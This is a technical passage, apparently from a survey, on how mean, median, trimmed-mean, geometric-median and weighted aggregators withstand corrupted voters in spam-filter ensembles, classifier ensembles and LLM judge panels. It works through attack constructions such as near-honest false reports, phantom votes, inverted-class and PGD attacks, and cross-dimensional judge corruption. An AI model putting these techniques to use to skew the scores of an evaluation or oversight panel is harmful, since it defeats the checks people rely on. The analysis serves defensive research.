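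The interval extends $f/2$ places to either side of the middle of the uncorrupted scores. Researchers in distributed computing call this kind of guarantee *median validity*. *SENATE* (2018), a consensus protocol for wireless networks, requires the agreed value to be within $t$ places of the median of the working nodes' values, where $t$ is the largest number of faulty nodes the protocol tolerates. *A Fair and Resilient Decentralized Clock Network for Transaction Ordering* (2023) describes a way for computers to agree on a timestamp that is within $f/2$ places (rounded up) of the honest median if messages arrive on time, and within $f$ places if they don't. Neither guarantee limits the distance in value. In profile B, moving one place can change the score from 0.95 to 0.40.

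Late messages do more damage when the server doesn't wait for them. *DORA* (2023), which concerns networks that report outside data such as prices, analyses protocols that take the median of only $2f+1$ out of $3f+1$ reports. Suppose there are ten filters, three of them corrupted. Six honest filters score a spam email 0.90, one scores it 0.40, and the corrupted ones report 0.10. The median of all ten reports is 0.90. But if the server uses only the first seven to arrive, and these include all three false reports, the 0.40 and three of the 0.90s, the median is 0.40. The attack has moved the median from the top of the honest range to the bottom, though it is still a score that an honest filter reported.

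The median is also no longer guaranteed to stay within the range of clean values once half the predictions are corrupted. In the robot experiments of *Median Temporal Ensembling*, the number of predictions available at each step alternated between seven and eight, so at some steps exactly half were corrupted. At those steps, the usual median averaged a clean value and a corrupted one, and it fell outside the clean range 71–84% of the time.

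When fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted, the robot could often tolerate the worst attack possible within the range. One simulated attacker replaced the corrupted predictions with whatever values moved the median farthest at each step. With a nominal three of every seven predictions corrupted, the robot succeeded 95.5% of the time at moving a can and 83.5% of the time at a second task. A variant that kept pushing in the same direction from step to step reduced these rates to 88% and 65%. Each email gets a separate decision, so errors don't build up from one email to the next as they can across the robot's steps.

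### A claim about five jurors

It is easy to confuse a median that stays within the range of the honest scores with one that equals the honest median. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) use five LLMs to score medical answers for seven kinds of harm, such as factual errors and breaches of privacy. They take the median score for each kind and mark the answer as critical if any median reaches 0.4. They claim that if two jurors are unreliable, the result equals the median of the other three, and conclude that "up to two adversarial or unreliable jurors cannot corrupt the verdict".

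One of the paper's examples shows that this is wrong. Five jurors scored an answer about a girl with a fever for informational harm, giving 0.30, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50. The median is 0.60, so the answer is critical. If the two jurors at 0.60 report 0 instead, the sorted scores are 0, 0, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The median falls to 0.30, although the median of the three reliable jurors is 0.50. No other kind of harm had a median above 0.20, so the answer is no longer critical.

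The mistake is to assume that the two false scores fall at opposite ends. Removing the lowest and highest of five scores doesn't change the median, so if one corrupted juror reported 0 and the other reported 1, the median would be that of the other three scores. When both report 0, the median is the lowest of the three reliable scores. In this example, any two jurors other than the one at 0.30 can change the verdict this way, which makes 6 of the 10 possible pairs. Two scores of 0.39 would also change it.

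Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa point out that this verdict may be a false alarm, since the answer correctly identifies a textbook case of typhoid fever. If so, the attack would have corrected it. In their other worked example, no juror scored the answer above 0.30 for any kind of harm, so the median guarantees that two corrupted jurors can't make the verdict critical, whatever they report.

### What happens in a large ensemble

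In a large ensemble, the size of the shift depends on how the honest scores are distributed. Let $F(t)$ be the fraction of honest scores at or below $t$. Suppose the attacker corrupts a random fraction $a < 1/2$ of the voters and they all report something very low. The fraction of all reports at or below $t$ is then $a + (1-a)F(t)$. The median is the point where this equals one half, which gives

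$$F(\text{median}) = \frac{0.5-a}{1-a}.$$

When a fraction $a$ of the voters is corrupted, the median moves from the 50% quantile of the honest scores down to the $(0.5-a)/(1-a)$ quantile. If 30% of the voters are corrupted, about 29% of the honest scores fall below the median.

How far down that is depends on where the honest scores are. Take two large ensembles that both have a mean of 0.70. In the clustered one, the honest scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the polarised one, 60% of the honest voters report 0.95 and 40% report 0.325. When the corrupted voters all report 0, the results are:

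| Corrupted | Quantile | Median, clustered | Median, polarised | Mean, either ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 38% | 0.67 | 0.325 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 29% | 0.64 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 17% | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.42 |

When 30% of the voters are corrupted, the clustered ensemble's mean is 0.49, just below the threshold, and its median is 0.64, well above it. In the polarised ensemble, the median is already wrong with 20% corrupted, while the mean is still right.

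The attacker overturns the median once the quantile drops to $q$, the fraction of honest voters who score the email below 0.5. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{0.5-q}{1-q}.$$

This limit is 48.8% for the clustered ensemble, where $q$ is only 2.3%, and 16.7% for the polarised one. The mean fails at 28.6% for both ensembles. With $p = 1-q$, the formula becomes $1 - 1/(2p)$, which is also the limit for always-wrong voters placed at random. The two limits match because, when the honest majority is right, voting against it is the same as voting against the truth.

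An attacker who can choose which voters to corrupt picks those whose honest scores are above the median. Corrupting a fraction $a$ of the voters this way lowers the median to the $0.5-a$ quantile of the original honest scores, and the limits become 47.7% and 10%.

Quiet reports of 0.49 overturn the median at the same limits. They cannot overturn the mean if only a minority of voters is corrupted, and with 30% corrupted they leave it at 0.637 in both ensembles. The median's advantage in the clustered ensemble therefore holds only against extreme reports. If the attacker is limited to quiet ones, the mean is safer there too.

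### Added voters are weaker than replaced ones

So far the attacker has taken over existing voters, but in an open network it may be easier to add new ones under false identities. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) bounds the damage from replaced voters in a majority vote. Each one can reduce the correct label's lead over the strongest wrong label by at most two votes, because it can take a vote from the correct label and give it to the wrong one. An added voter takes no vote away from the correct label, so it can reduce the lead by at most one.

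The worst-case error rate for $c$ corrupted voters is the fraction of clean test examples on which the correct label leads by at most $2c$ votes, plus a small allowance for sampling error. In one experiment, 25 classifiers decided whether a printed character was in italics. The error rate was about 6% without corruption and at most 10% with five corrupted voters. Computing the bound requires labelled test examples but no simulated attack. The bound also covers corrupted voters whose scores fall only just on the wrong side of the threshold, because scores of 0.49 and 0 count as the same vote.

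For the median, *Safe Voting* (2020) states the rule for added voters as two added voters for each place that the median moves. A voter who would otherwise have abstained also counts as added. These are the numbers of voters needed to change the decision, if the attacker may choose which ones to replace:

| | Replaced, reporting 0 | Added, reporting 0 | Added, reporting 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A, mean | 2 | 3 | 149 |
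| Profile A, median | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Profile B, mean | 2 | 4 | 185 |
| Profile B, median | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To flip the median, an attacker must add exactly twice as many voters as they would have to replace. The last column shows that reports just below the threshold have little effect on the mean. Each added report of 0.49 falls short by only 0.01, so it takes 149 of them to cancel profile A's surplus of 1.49.

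Replacing voters at random loses this factor of two on average, because about half of the replaced voters were already below the median, and replacing one of those with another low report does not move the median.

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies added votes at Optimism, a blockchain organisation where a panel of voters decides how much money to give to projects that have already proved useful. If the rules ignore voters who give a project nothing, opponents can each give it a tiny amount so that their votes count and lower the result. Yu and colleagues call these *phantom votes*. Their example has four votes of 0 and four of 100, so the mean and the median are both 50. One more vote of 0 lowers the mean to 44.4 and the median to 0.

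Their general result is that $k$ phantom votes lower the median by about $k/2$ places. The bound holds, but one of the four cases in the proof has an error. When the numbers of real and phantom votes are both odd, the printed formula is one place too high. For profile A, adding one 0 would raise the median from 0.68 to 0.71 under this formula, but a low vote can't raise the median. The correct value is 0.65.

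Yu and colleagues also simulated 133 voters and 374 projects, this time with a fixed set of voters, so the attackers replaced votes instead of adding them. Attacks by individual voters distorted the mean roughly ten times as much as the median. When projects coordinated their supporters, the distortion scores were about 9,166 for the mean and 9,233 for the median. That difference of less than 1% doesn't support their conclusion that the median suffers "far more" in large attacks. Their example with the gap between 0 and 100 is better evidence, because it shows when the median is vulnerable.

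### How lies inside the honest range get past trimming

Trimming works badly if the false reports aren't extreme. Suppose the three most confident filters in profile A all report 0.42. The sorted reports are

$$0.35,\ 0.42,\ 0.42,\ 0.42,\ 0.45,\ 0.58,\ 0.62,\ 0.68,\ 0.74.$$

With $k=2$, the server drops two honest scores from the high end, but at the low end it drops the honest 0.35 and only one of the false reports. The remaining five scores average 0.498, so the spam gets through. The plain mean is 0.52, which still blocks it.

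A false report that the server trims still has an effect, because the server also trims an honest score at the other end. Reports of 0 from profile A's two most confident filters therefore lower its trimmed mean to 0.536, and reports of 0.35 lower it to the same value. Schroth and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean searches for this point at the edge of the trimmed range, where a false report has its full effect and is least conspicuous. In their simulations of 32 agents learning a model together, the aggregator that an attack was designed for usually performed worst under that attack.

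The idea comes from an attack on distributed training in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019). The paper showed that attackers could defeat the defences with messages close to the honest ones, and without seeing everyone's data. Earlier work had assumed otherwise on both points.

The attack treats each number in a training message separately. The attacker first computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that number across the corrupted workers' own honest results, as an estimate for all workers. It then calculates how many honest workers it needs to form a majority with the corrupted ones, which is 2 if 24 of 50 workers are corrupted. The attacker chooses the largest $z$ for which two honest workers are still likely to be beyond $\mu + z\sigma$, and all the corrupted workers report $\mu + z\sigma$. If at least two honest workers are farther out, the false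 value is the median. Rules that keep the values closest to the median then keep the false ones and discard honest ones.

For this example Baruch and colleagues use $z = 1.75$, the point that 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond, because 2 is 4% of 50. But the two workers have to come from the 26 honest ones, and 2 out of 26 gives $z \approx 1.43$. If the honest values are independent and normal, the chance that at least two of them lie beyond the false value is only about 28% at 1.75, compared with 60% at 1.43. The error makes little difference to the attack, because the median still ends up near the top of the honest range when too few honest workers are beyond the false value. Baruch and colleagues also found that a shift of one standard deviation was sometimes enough to give the attacker control.

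Small shifts in the same direction add up when they are repeated over many training rounds and across a model's parameters, which can number in the millions. With 20% of the workers corrupted, the attack reduced a CIFAR-10 image classifier's accuracy by 50%. Shifts can't accumulate this way in a single ensemble vote, where each voter reports only one number, but the attacker can still change the result if the honest scores are close to the threshold or fall on both sides of it.

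The same values also defeated Krum, a rule that outputs the report with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. False reports that agree count as close neighbours, so they make any honest report near them look central. In profile A, when the filters at 0.68, 0.62 and 0.58 report 0.49, Krum picks the honest score of 0.45. The three false reports are close to it, while the scores of the four filters that recognise the spam are spread between 0.74 and 0.92.

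## Experiments that set several attacks against several aggregators

A worked example shows how an attack defeats an aggregator on one email. An ensemble's accuracy also depends on how often real honest scores resemble profile A, profile B or neither, which only experiments with trained models can measure. Two studies ran several attacks against several aggregators, one with classifiers and one with LLM judges.

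### Seventeen classifiers, four of them corrupted

Dhasade and colleagues divided the training examples of each dataset among 17 voters, trained one classifier per voter, and let an attacker replace the outputs of four of the voters. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AG-News contains news articles in four classes. The server combined the voters' class probabilities with the mean, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or the trimmed mean. They averaged each accuracy over five runs.

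They used six attacks:

| Attack | What each corrupted voter reports |
|---|---|
| Logit flipping | Its own output multiplied by −2 |
| Strongest Inverted Attack, black-box | 1 for its own most probable class other than the true one |
| Strongest Inverted Attack, white-box | 1 for the class, other than the true one, that the honest aggregate ranks highest |
| Loss Maximization Attack | 1 for the class that the honest aggregate ranks lowest |
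| Class Prior Attack | 1 for the class least similar to the winner of the honest average |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | Probabilities that a step-by-step search finds most damaging |

A voter that reports 1 for one class reports 0 for all the others.

Logit flipping is similar to score inversion but applies to multiple classes. Suppose a voter's logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 0, which give honest probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Multiplying the logits by −2 changes the probabilities to 0.00, 0.02 and 0.98, so most of the support moves to the class the voter ranked last, not to its second choice. The printed formula multiplies the probabilities by −2 instead of the logits, so it needs a further step to produce a valid report. If that step is softmax, the reported probabilities are more even, at 0.09, 0.41 and 0.50. With 100 classes, this version is close to an abstention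 because nearly every class gets about 0.01.

The white-box Strongest Inverted Attack instead concentrates all the false support on one strong rival. The attacker runs the server's aggregator on the honest outputs, finds the runner-up, and has all four corrupted voters report it with full confidence. The attacker must know the true label. If the honest aggregate is already wrong, the attack supports the wrong winner, so it never corrects a mistake by accident, which an anti-median attack can do.

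PGD needs the most knowledge. It repeatedly adjusts the four false reports in the direction that most increases the aggregator's error. The version in these experiments measures error by comparing the two leading classes, which steers the search toward the decision boundary.

Most of these distinctions disappear in a yes-or-no problem like spam filtering, because there is only one wrong class and so no choice between strong and weak rivals. Both versions of the Strongest Inverted Attack then amount to always voting for the wrong class, and the Loss Maximization Attack becomes an anti-median attack with extreme reports.

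### The mean and the median change places

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, in percent, with a moderate difference between the voters' training data:

| | No attack | Logit flipping | Inverted, black-box | Loss Max. | Class Prior | Inverted, white-box | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.0 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 56.0 | 39.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 73.6 | 65.8 | 62.3 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 41.7 |
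| Geometric median | 77.0 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 59.6 | 39.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.8 | 74.8 | 71.5 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 60.8 | 44.9 |

The mean beats the coordinate-wise median by 13 points under logit flipping but loses to it by 7 under the white-box Strongest Inverted Attack. The order also reverses on CIFAR-10, where the mean wins 65.4% to 56.7% under flipping and loses 42.7% to 49.3% under the inverted attack. AG-News shows the same pattern, but the median's lead under the inverted attack (74.4% to 72.6%) is smaller than the variation between runs.

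Almost all of the reversal comes from the mean. When the attack changes from logit flipping to the white-box inverted attack, the mean loses 22.8 points and the median only 2.9. The median stays between 62% and 66% under every attack except PGD. This matches its sensitivity curve, which varies little with the content of a false report.

Two invented images reproduce the pattern. On the first, nine of the 17 voters recognise the animal and give the right class 0.80 and a rival class 0.05. The other eight have seen few such animals. They give the right class 0.03 and the rival 0.08, and each puts its remaining 0.89 on a different wrong class. On the second image, all 17 voters give the right class 0.55 and the rival 0.35. The attacker controls four voters, all from the nine experts in the first case, and a flipped voter reports about 0 for both classes. The scores for the right class and the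 rival are then:

| | Mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1, logit flipping | 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.03 and 0.05 |
| Image 1, inverted attack | 0.25 and 0.29 | 0.03 and 0.08 |
| Image 2, logit flipping | 0.42 and 0.27 | 0.55 and 0.35 |
| Image 2, inverted attack | 0.42 and 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.35 |

The mean classifies both images correctly under flipping and neither under the inverted attack. The median gets the first image wrong and the second right under both attacks. On the first image, the correct class has only a bare majority of experts, and losing any of them moves its median into the scores of the uninformative voters. On the second, the voters agree, so four extreme reports can't move the median. A trimmed mean that drops four scores from each end would classify both images correctly under both attacks, although in the experiment it scored between the mean and the median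 under each attack.

Coordination accounts for much of the mean's loss. In the black-box inverted attack, each corrupted voter picks its wrong class separately, so the false support is often spread over several classes. In the white-box version, all four support the same wrong class. The mean scores 17 points lower against the white-box version, while the median scores slightly higher. When Dhasade and colleagues gave each of the four corrupted voters a different attack, the mean came first among the fixed rules on CIFAR-100 with 73.1%, ahead of the trimmed mean (72.3%), the geometric median (71.7%) and the coordinate-wise median (65.7%).

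The Loss Maximization and Class Prior attacks also coordinate, but on a class that the honest voters consider implausible. Four reports of 1 give that class an average of at least 4/17, or 0.235. The mean therefore fails whenever the 13 honest voters give the right class less than about 0.31 on average, which happens often when many voters haven't learned the class. The geometric median and the trimmed mean lose at most 3 points to these attacks, because the trimmed mean can discard four high scores for a class that nobody else supports, and the geometric median limits their pull. The inverted attack chooses a class that some honest voters support, so the false reports are harder to separate from honest ones.

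PGD lowered the accuracy of every fixed rule to 39–45% on CIFAR-100, 25–28% on CIFAR-10 and 53–55% on AG-News. DeepSet-TM, an aggregator that Dhasade and colleagues trained for the purpose, did better on all three. Increasing the attack's search steps from 50 to 150 hardly changed the results on AG-News, so the attack was not limited by a lack of computation.

With the mean, accuracy is 17 points lower under PGD than under the inverted attack, a surprisingly large gap. Because the mean is linear, the four corrupted voters do the most damage by putting everything on the rival class with the highest total among the uncorrupted voters. The inverted attack does the same, except that it picks the runner-up among all 17 honest outputs, which is sometimes a different class. The gap is about as large on AG-News, where there are only three wrong classes to choose from. The two attacks probably differ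 in something besides the content of the reports, such as which four voters they corrupt.

### What the voters learned from

Classifier owners rarely have identical data. To imitate this, Dhasade and colleagues divided each class's examples among the voters in random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the shares are. When $\alpha$ is small, a few voters receive most of the examples of a class and the rest get very few. This produces many images like the first one above.

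These are the CIFAR-100 accuracies at three levels:

| | No attack | Logit flipping | Inverted, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.3$, mean | 77.9 | 75.6 | 44.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$, coordinate-wise median | 65.0 | 55.1 | 50.7 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, mean | 80.0 | 78.8 | 56.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, coordinate-wise median | 73.6 | 65.8 | 62.9 |
| $\alpha = 0.8$, mean | 81.4 | 80.5 | 62.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.8$, coordinate-wise median | 77.6 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

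Without an attack, the median trails the mean by 4 points when the training data are relatively similar and by 13 when they are very different. Under the inverted attack, the median leads by 6 to 7 points however much the data differ.

Whether the median's loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker uses the white-box inverted attack on a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of images. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the median is 6.4 points less accurate than the mean on clean images and 6.9 points more accurate on attacked ones, so its overall accuracy is higher only if $q$ exceeds 48%. This threshold is 68% at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 37% at $\alpha = 0.8$. The trimmed mean has a lower threshold of 31% at $\alpha = 0.5$, because it is only 2.2 points less accurate than the mean on clean images and 4.8 points more accurate on attacked ones. These thresholds are calculated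 as if all mistakes were equally serious, which would be wrong for a server where an attacker cares about a few particular inputs.

Adding voters didn't consistently help either. At $\alpha = 0.3$, Dhasade and colleagues also tried 10 voters with three corrupted and 25 with five. The corrupted fraction falls from 30% to 20%, but the mean's accuracy under the white-box inverted attack also falls, from 44.3% to 40.1%. With the same training set split among more voters, each learns from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller corrupted fraction. The gap between the mean and the coordinate-wise median is widest with 10 voters under logit flipping, where the mean's accuracy is 75.1% and the median's is 45.6%.

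They also tested *randomised ablation*, which ignores a few voters at random, aggregates the rest, repeats this 100 times and takes a majority vote over the results. At $\alpha = 0.3$ it raised the mean's accuracy under the white-box inverted attack from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered it slightly under the Loss Maximization Attack. Only the trimmed mean improved under all five attacks in this test, but its gain under the white-box inverted attack was just 0.3 points.

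### Three judges and four kinds of false score

Acharya and colleagues tested LLM judges instead of classifiers. They formed four panels of three judges from a pool of 13 open-weight models and compared the mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, which they call RoPoLL. With three scores, dropping the highest and the lowest leaves the median, so a trimmed mean would equal the coordinate-wise median.

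The judges scored answers from three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 has five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, which people rated from 0 to 4. UltraFeedback has four attributes, with GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5 as the reference. HelpSteer 3 uses one number to compare two answers. If a panel combines these numbers, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median are the same rule, so this benchmark can't be used to compare them.

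For each answer, every judge had the same independent chance $r$ of having its scores replaced, from 0 to 50%. The replacement took one of four forms, where $K$ is the top of the scale and $y^*$ is the reference rating:

- *Zeros*: every attribute gets 0, as happens when the software can't read a judge's reply.
- *Inverted*: every attribute gets $K - y^*$, the mirror image of the reference rating.
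- *Bimodal-random*: each attribute gets 0 or $K$, with a separate coin toss for each.
- *Cauchy-far*: each attribute gets $y^* + 10$ plus a draw from a very heavy-tailed distribution, so most of the values are far off the scale.

Dhasade and colleagues always corrupted four of 17 voters, a clear minority, but here the number of corrupted judges varies. At least two of the three are corrupted with probability $3r^2 - 2r^3$, which is 3% at $r = 10\%$, 22% at $r = 30\%$ and 50% at $r = 50\%$. No symmetric rule can be relied on when two or more judges are corrupted, so the results include some answers on which even a robust rule should fail.

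Acharya and colleagues measure root-mean-square error (RMSE) against the reference ratings, so lower is better. They show the coordinate-wise median's errors only in graphs.

| False scores | Panel and benchmark | Mean | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | Lowest | Up to 6.4% higher than the mean | Not stated |
| Zeros and inverted, up to 50% | Medium panel, all benchmarks | Within 0.3 of the geometric median | Within 0.3 of the mean | Close to the geometric median |
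| Bimodal-random, 30% | Small panel, HelpSteer 2 | About 1.45 | 1.18 | Higher than the geometric median (medium panel) |
| Cauchy-far, 40% | Medium panel, HelpSteer 2 | About 4,951 | About 9.2 | Close to the geometric median |

The medium panel's models have 89 billion parameters between them and the small panel's 38 billion.

The mean's error under cauchy-far is weaker evidence for robust rules than its size suggests, because it depends on the server accepting scores outside the HelpSteer 2 scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Clipping the scores would turn most of these reports into 4s and most of the others into 0s, so the mean could never be off by more than 4 on any attribute. The distribution also has no finite variance, so a few enormous draws dominate the RMSE and another run could give a very different figure. The geometric median's error of 9.2 is also useless on this scale, since a panel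 that always answered 2 would never be off by more than 2 on any attribute. At $r = 40\%$, two or three judges are corrupted on 35% of the answers, and their scores then pull the geometric median off the scale.

When scores were replaced with zeros or inverted, the mean did about as well as the robust rules. Acharya and colleagues explain this by calling the corruptions "mean-preserving", but their own formula for the bias contradicts that. If the right score is 3 and a judge reports 0 on 30% of answers, the expected mean falls to 2.1.

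A simpler explanation is that the mean makes frequent small errors and the median makes rare large ones. Suppose that honest judges are exactly right and that every false report is the same distance $D$ from the truth, on the same side. With $j$ corrupted judges out of three, the mean is off by $jD/3$. Both medians are exact when $j$ is 0 or 1 and off by the full $D$ when $j$ is 2 or 3. The mean squared errors are

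$$\text{mean: } \frac{D^2(r + 2r^2)}{3}, \qquad \text{median: } D^2(3r^2 - 2r^3),$$

and they are equal at $r = 1/6$. Below that rate the median has the smaller error, and above it the mean does. With $D = 3$, the RMSE at $r = 10\%$ is 0.60 for the mean and 0.50 for the median. At $r = 30\%$ it is 1.20 and 1.39. Real judges disagree even when nobody interferes, which makes such differences harder to see, so a gap of at most 0.3 is unsurprising.

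Bimodal-random corruption gives a more informative comparison because all the scores stay on the scale. On the small panel, switching from the mean to the geometric median lowered the error by about 19% with the same three judges. In one version of their abstract, Acharya and colleagues claim reductions of "one to three orders of magnitude" for both heavy-tailed and cross-dimensional attacks. Bimodal-random is their cross-dimensional attack, and the reduction measured here is far less than tenfold.

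They also compare the small panel with Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, whose error under the same corruption was 1.55. When a single judge's scores are replaced, there are no other scores to offset them, so this comparison favours any panel. Even the plain mean of the three small judges has a lower error. About a quarter of the improvement from 1.55 to 1.18 comes from using a panel, and the rest comes from the choice of aggregator.

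### Scores that are plausible singly but not together

A *cross-dimensional* attack uses scores that look normal one attribute at a time but form an odd combination. Acharya and colleagues give an example with a true rating of (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, three honest judges who report scores close to it, and a corrupted judge who reports (0, 5). Both 0 and 5 are allowed scores, but (0, 5) is far from the honest cluster. The coordinate-wise median may fail to detect this, as they argue, but with three honest scores and one false score per attribute, each attribute's median still lies between honest scores.

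The coordinate-wise median has a weakness when the honest judges disagree. Suppose the true scores are (2, 2) and two honest judges report (1.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 2.5). One is stricter, but each gives the two attributes equal scores. A third, corrupted judge reports either (0, 4) or (1.5, 2.5).

| False report | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (1.33, 2.67) | (1.5, 2.5) | (1.71, 2.29) |
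| Distance from the truth | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| (1.5, 2.5) | (1.83, 2.17) | (1.5, 2.5) | (1.71, 2.29) |
| Distance from the truth | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Each number in the second false report matches a score that an honest judge gave, so checking each attribute separately would find nothing wrong. The coordinate-wise median still equals the attacker's report, which combines the strict judge's score on the first attribute with the lenient judge's score on the second, a combination neither judge gave.

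The geometric median uses both attributes at once. Each report pulls the estimate towards itself with the same strength, whatever its distance. The corrupted judge pulls the estimate off the line between the two honest judges, who pull it back as it leaves that line. It settles where the three pulls cancel. That point is the same for both false reports because they lie in the same direction. The mean moves farther for the more distant report, and it is the best rule against the inconspicuous report but the worst against the extreme one.

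This holds for any panel of three with one bimodal-random report. Every false score is at one end of the scale, so on each attribute the median is whichever honest score is nearer that end. The distance from the coordinate-wise median to the midpoint of the two honest judges is therefore always half the distance between them. The geometric median is never farther from the midpoint and can be up to 42% closer. This fits the measured result that the coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median under bimodal-random corruption, though it doesn't cover answers on which two or three judges are corrupted.

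### A noise test that improved the scores

Acharya and colleagues ran a control experiment to check that the geometric median's advantage comes from resisting biased scores rather than from handling ordinary imprecision. They replaced a judge's scores with the reference rating plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.8, clipped to the scale. On HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback, all three aggregators became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, and the mean did slightly better than the other two.

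The improvement means that the noisy reference ratings were better than the judges' scores they replaced. Gaussian score noise is added to the voter's own score, whereas this corruption starts from the right answer. The experiment supports the claim that averaging suits independent errors centred on the truth, but it doesn't measure how much harm noise would do to a panel.

The real judges were not independent either. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. At 0.49, three equally correlated judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about two. This agrees with another measurement, in which errors fell as the panel grew from one judge to three and then levelled off.

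### Comparing the two studies

In both studies, the mean did well against errors that had no common direction. It performed best under logit flipping on CIFAR-100 and, narrowly, in the noisy-reference test. Robust rules also reduced performance in both studies when there was no corruption. The geometric median lowered accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-100 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and raised RMSE by at most 6.4% on the judge panels.

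The studies rank the geometric and coordinate-wise medians differently. The geometric median did better under bimodal-random corruption, but the coordinate-wise median did better under the white-box inverted attack, by about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4 on CIFAR-10. Bimodal-random reports point in a different direction each time, whereas the inverted attack sends four identical reports for a plausible rival class. Their pulls on the geometric median add up, while those of honest voters who favour different classes partly cancel out.

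The sizes of the effects can't be compared across the two studies, because the share of false reports and the range of the scores differ. Four false reports out of 17 are a minority, while two out of three are a majority. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but the cauchy-far scores are unbounded. The inverted attack and PGD respond to the other voters and to the aggregator, whereas each false judge follows a fixed rule, so the judge experiments may understate what a deliberate attacker could do. Neither study includes a majority vote on labels or adds noise to a voter's own score.

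The two measures of success also differ in that accuracy depends only on whether the right class wins, while RMSE depends on every shift in a score, even one that would not change a decision. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests LLMs on legal consultations, provides an example with no attacker involved. It uses the median of three LLM judges' scores and compares this with the mean for 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two parts of the rubric that require the most professional judgement, using the mean would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05. The largest shifts came from scores such as 1, 1 and 0, for which the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. That difference is a third of the scale, but with a pass mark of 0.5 the answer passes under both rules.

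## Learning which voters to trust

From a single email, a server can't tell whether a filter that disagrees with the others has reversed its answer or reported its actual one. If the same nine filters score thousands of emails and the server later learns which emails were spam, it can identify a filter that is wrong 80% of the time. The server can then reverse that filter's reports, which makes them right 80% of the time.

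A record like this requires stable voter identities and labels for past emails. It helps only if the same voters stay corrupted from one email to the next, which the threat model doesn't guarantee.

### How much weight a record justifies

Suppose voter $i$ gives the correct label with probability $p_i$, whether or not the email is spam. Suppose also that the voters err independently and that spam and other email are equally common. Write $v_i = +1$ if the voter answers "spam" and $-1$ if it doesn't. An answer of "spam" has probability $p_i$ if the email is spam and $1-p_i$ if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds of spam by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. The opposite answer divides the odds by the same number. Multiplying over all voters and taking logarithms gives

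$$\log\frac{\Pr[\text{spam}\mid v]}{\Pr[\text{not spam}\mid v]} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The server should block the email when this sum is positive. Under these assumptions, no other rule based on the same labels is right more often. Each voter's weight is the *log-odds* of its accuracy, and unlike the weights in an ordinary weighted vote, it can be negative.

| Voter | Accuracy | Weight |
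|---|---|---|
| Very good filter | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Ordinary filter | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Weak filter | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Random labels | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, always flipped | 0.20 | −1.39 |

A consistent flipper is as informative as the honest filter it replaced. With nine filters of accuracy 0.8, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time if the attacker flips three of them and 21.6% of the time if the attacker flips six. A vote with log-odds weights is right 98.0% of the time in both cases, the same as with no attack. The defence no longer requires fewer than half of the voters to be corrupted, because the labels show which group is reversed.

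Random labels do more lasting harm. If three of the nine filters output random labels, the majority vote is right 91.3% of the time. Giving them zero weight raises this to 94.2%, but the server can't recover the information the three filters used to supply.

Weights proportional to accuracy, like those of Sadig and colleagues, handle flippers less well. A flipper with accuracy 0.2 keeps a quarter of the weight of an honest filter with accuracy 0.8, and its vote still counts in the wrong direction.

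The server has to estimate $p_i$ from a limited record. A filter that is right on its first 20 emails has a measured accuracy of 1 and would get an infinite weight. A common correction adds one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake, which makes the weight $\log 21$, or 3.04.

The server could skip the record and use each voter's own score as $p_i$, adding up $\log(s_i/(1-s_i))$. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) found that this kind of pooling produced better-calibrated probabilities than simple averaging, with an average gap between predicted and observed frequencies of 0.130 instead of 0.161. But the rule lets corrupted voters choose their own weights. In profile A, the log-odds sum to 7.36. If the filter at 0.58 reports 0.0005 instead, its contribution changes from 0.32 to −7.60, which makes the total negative and lets the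 spam through.

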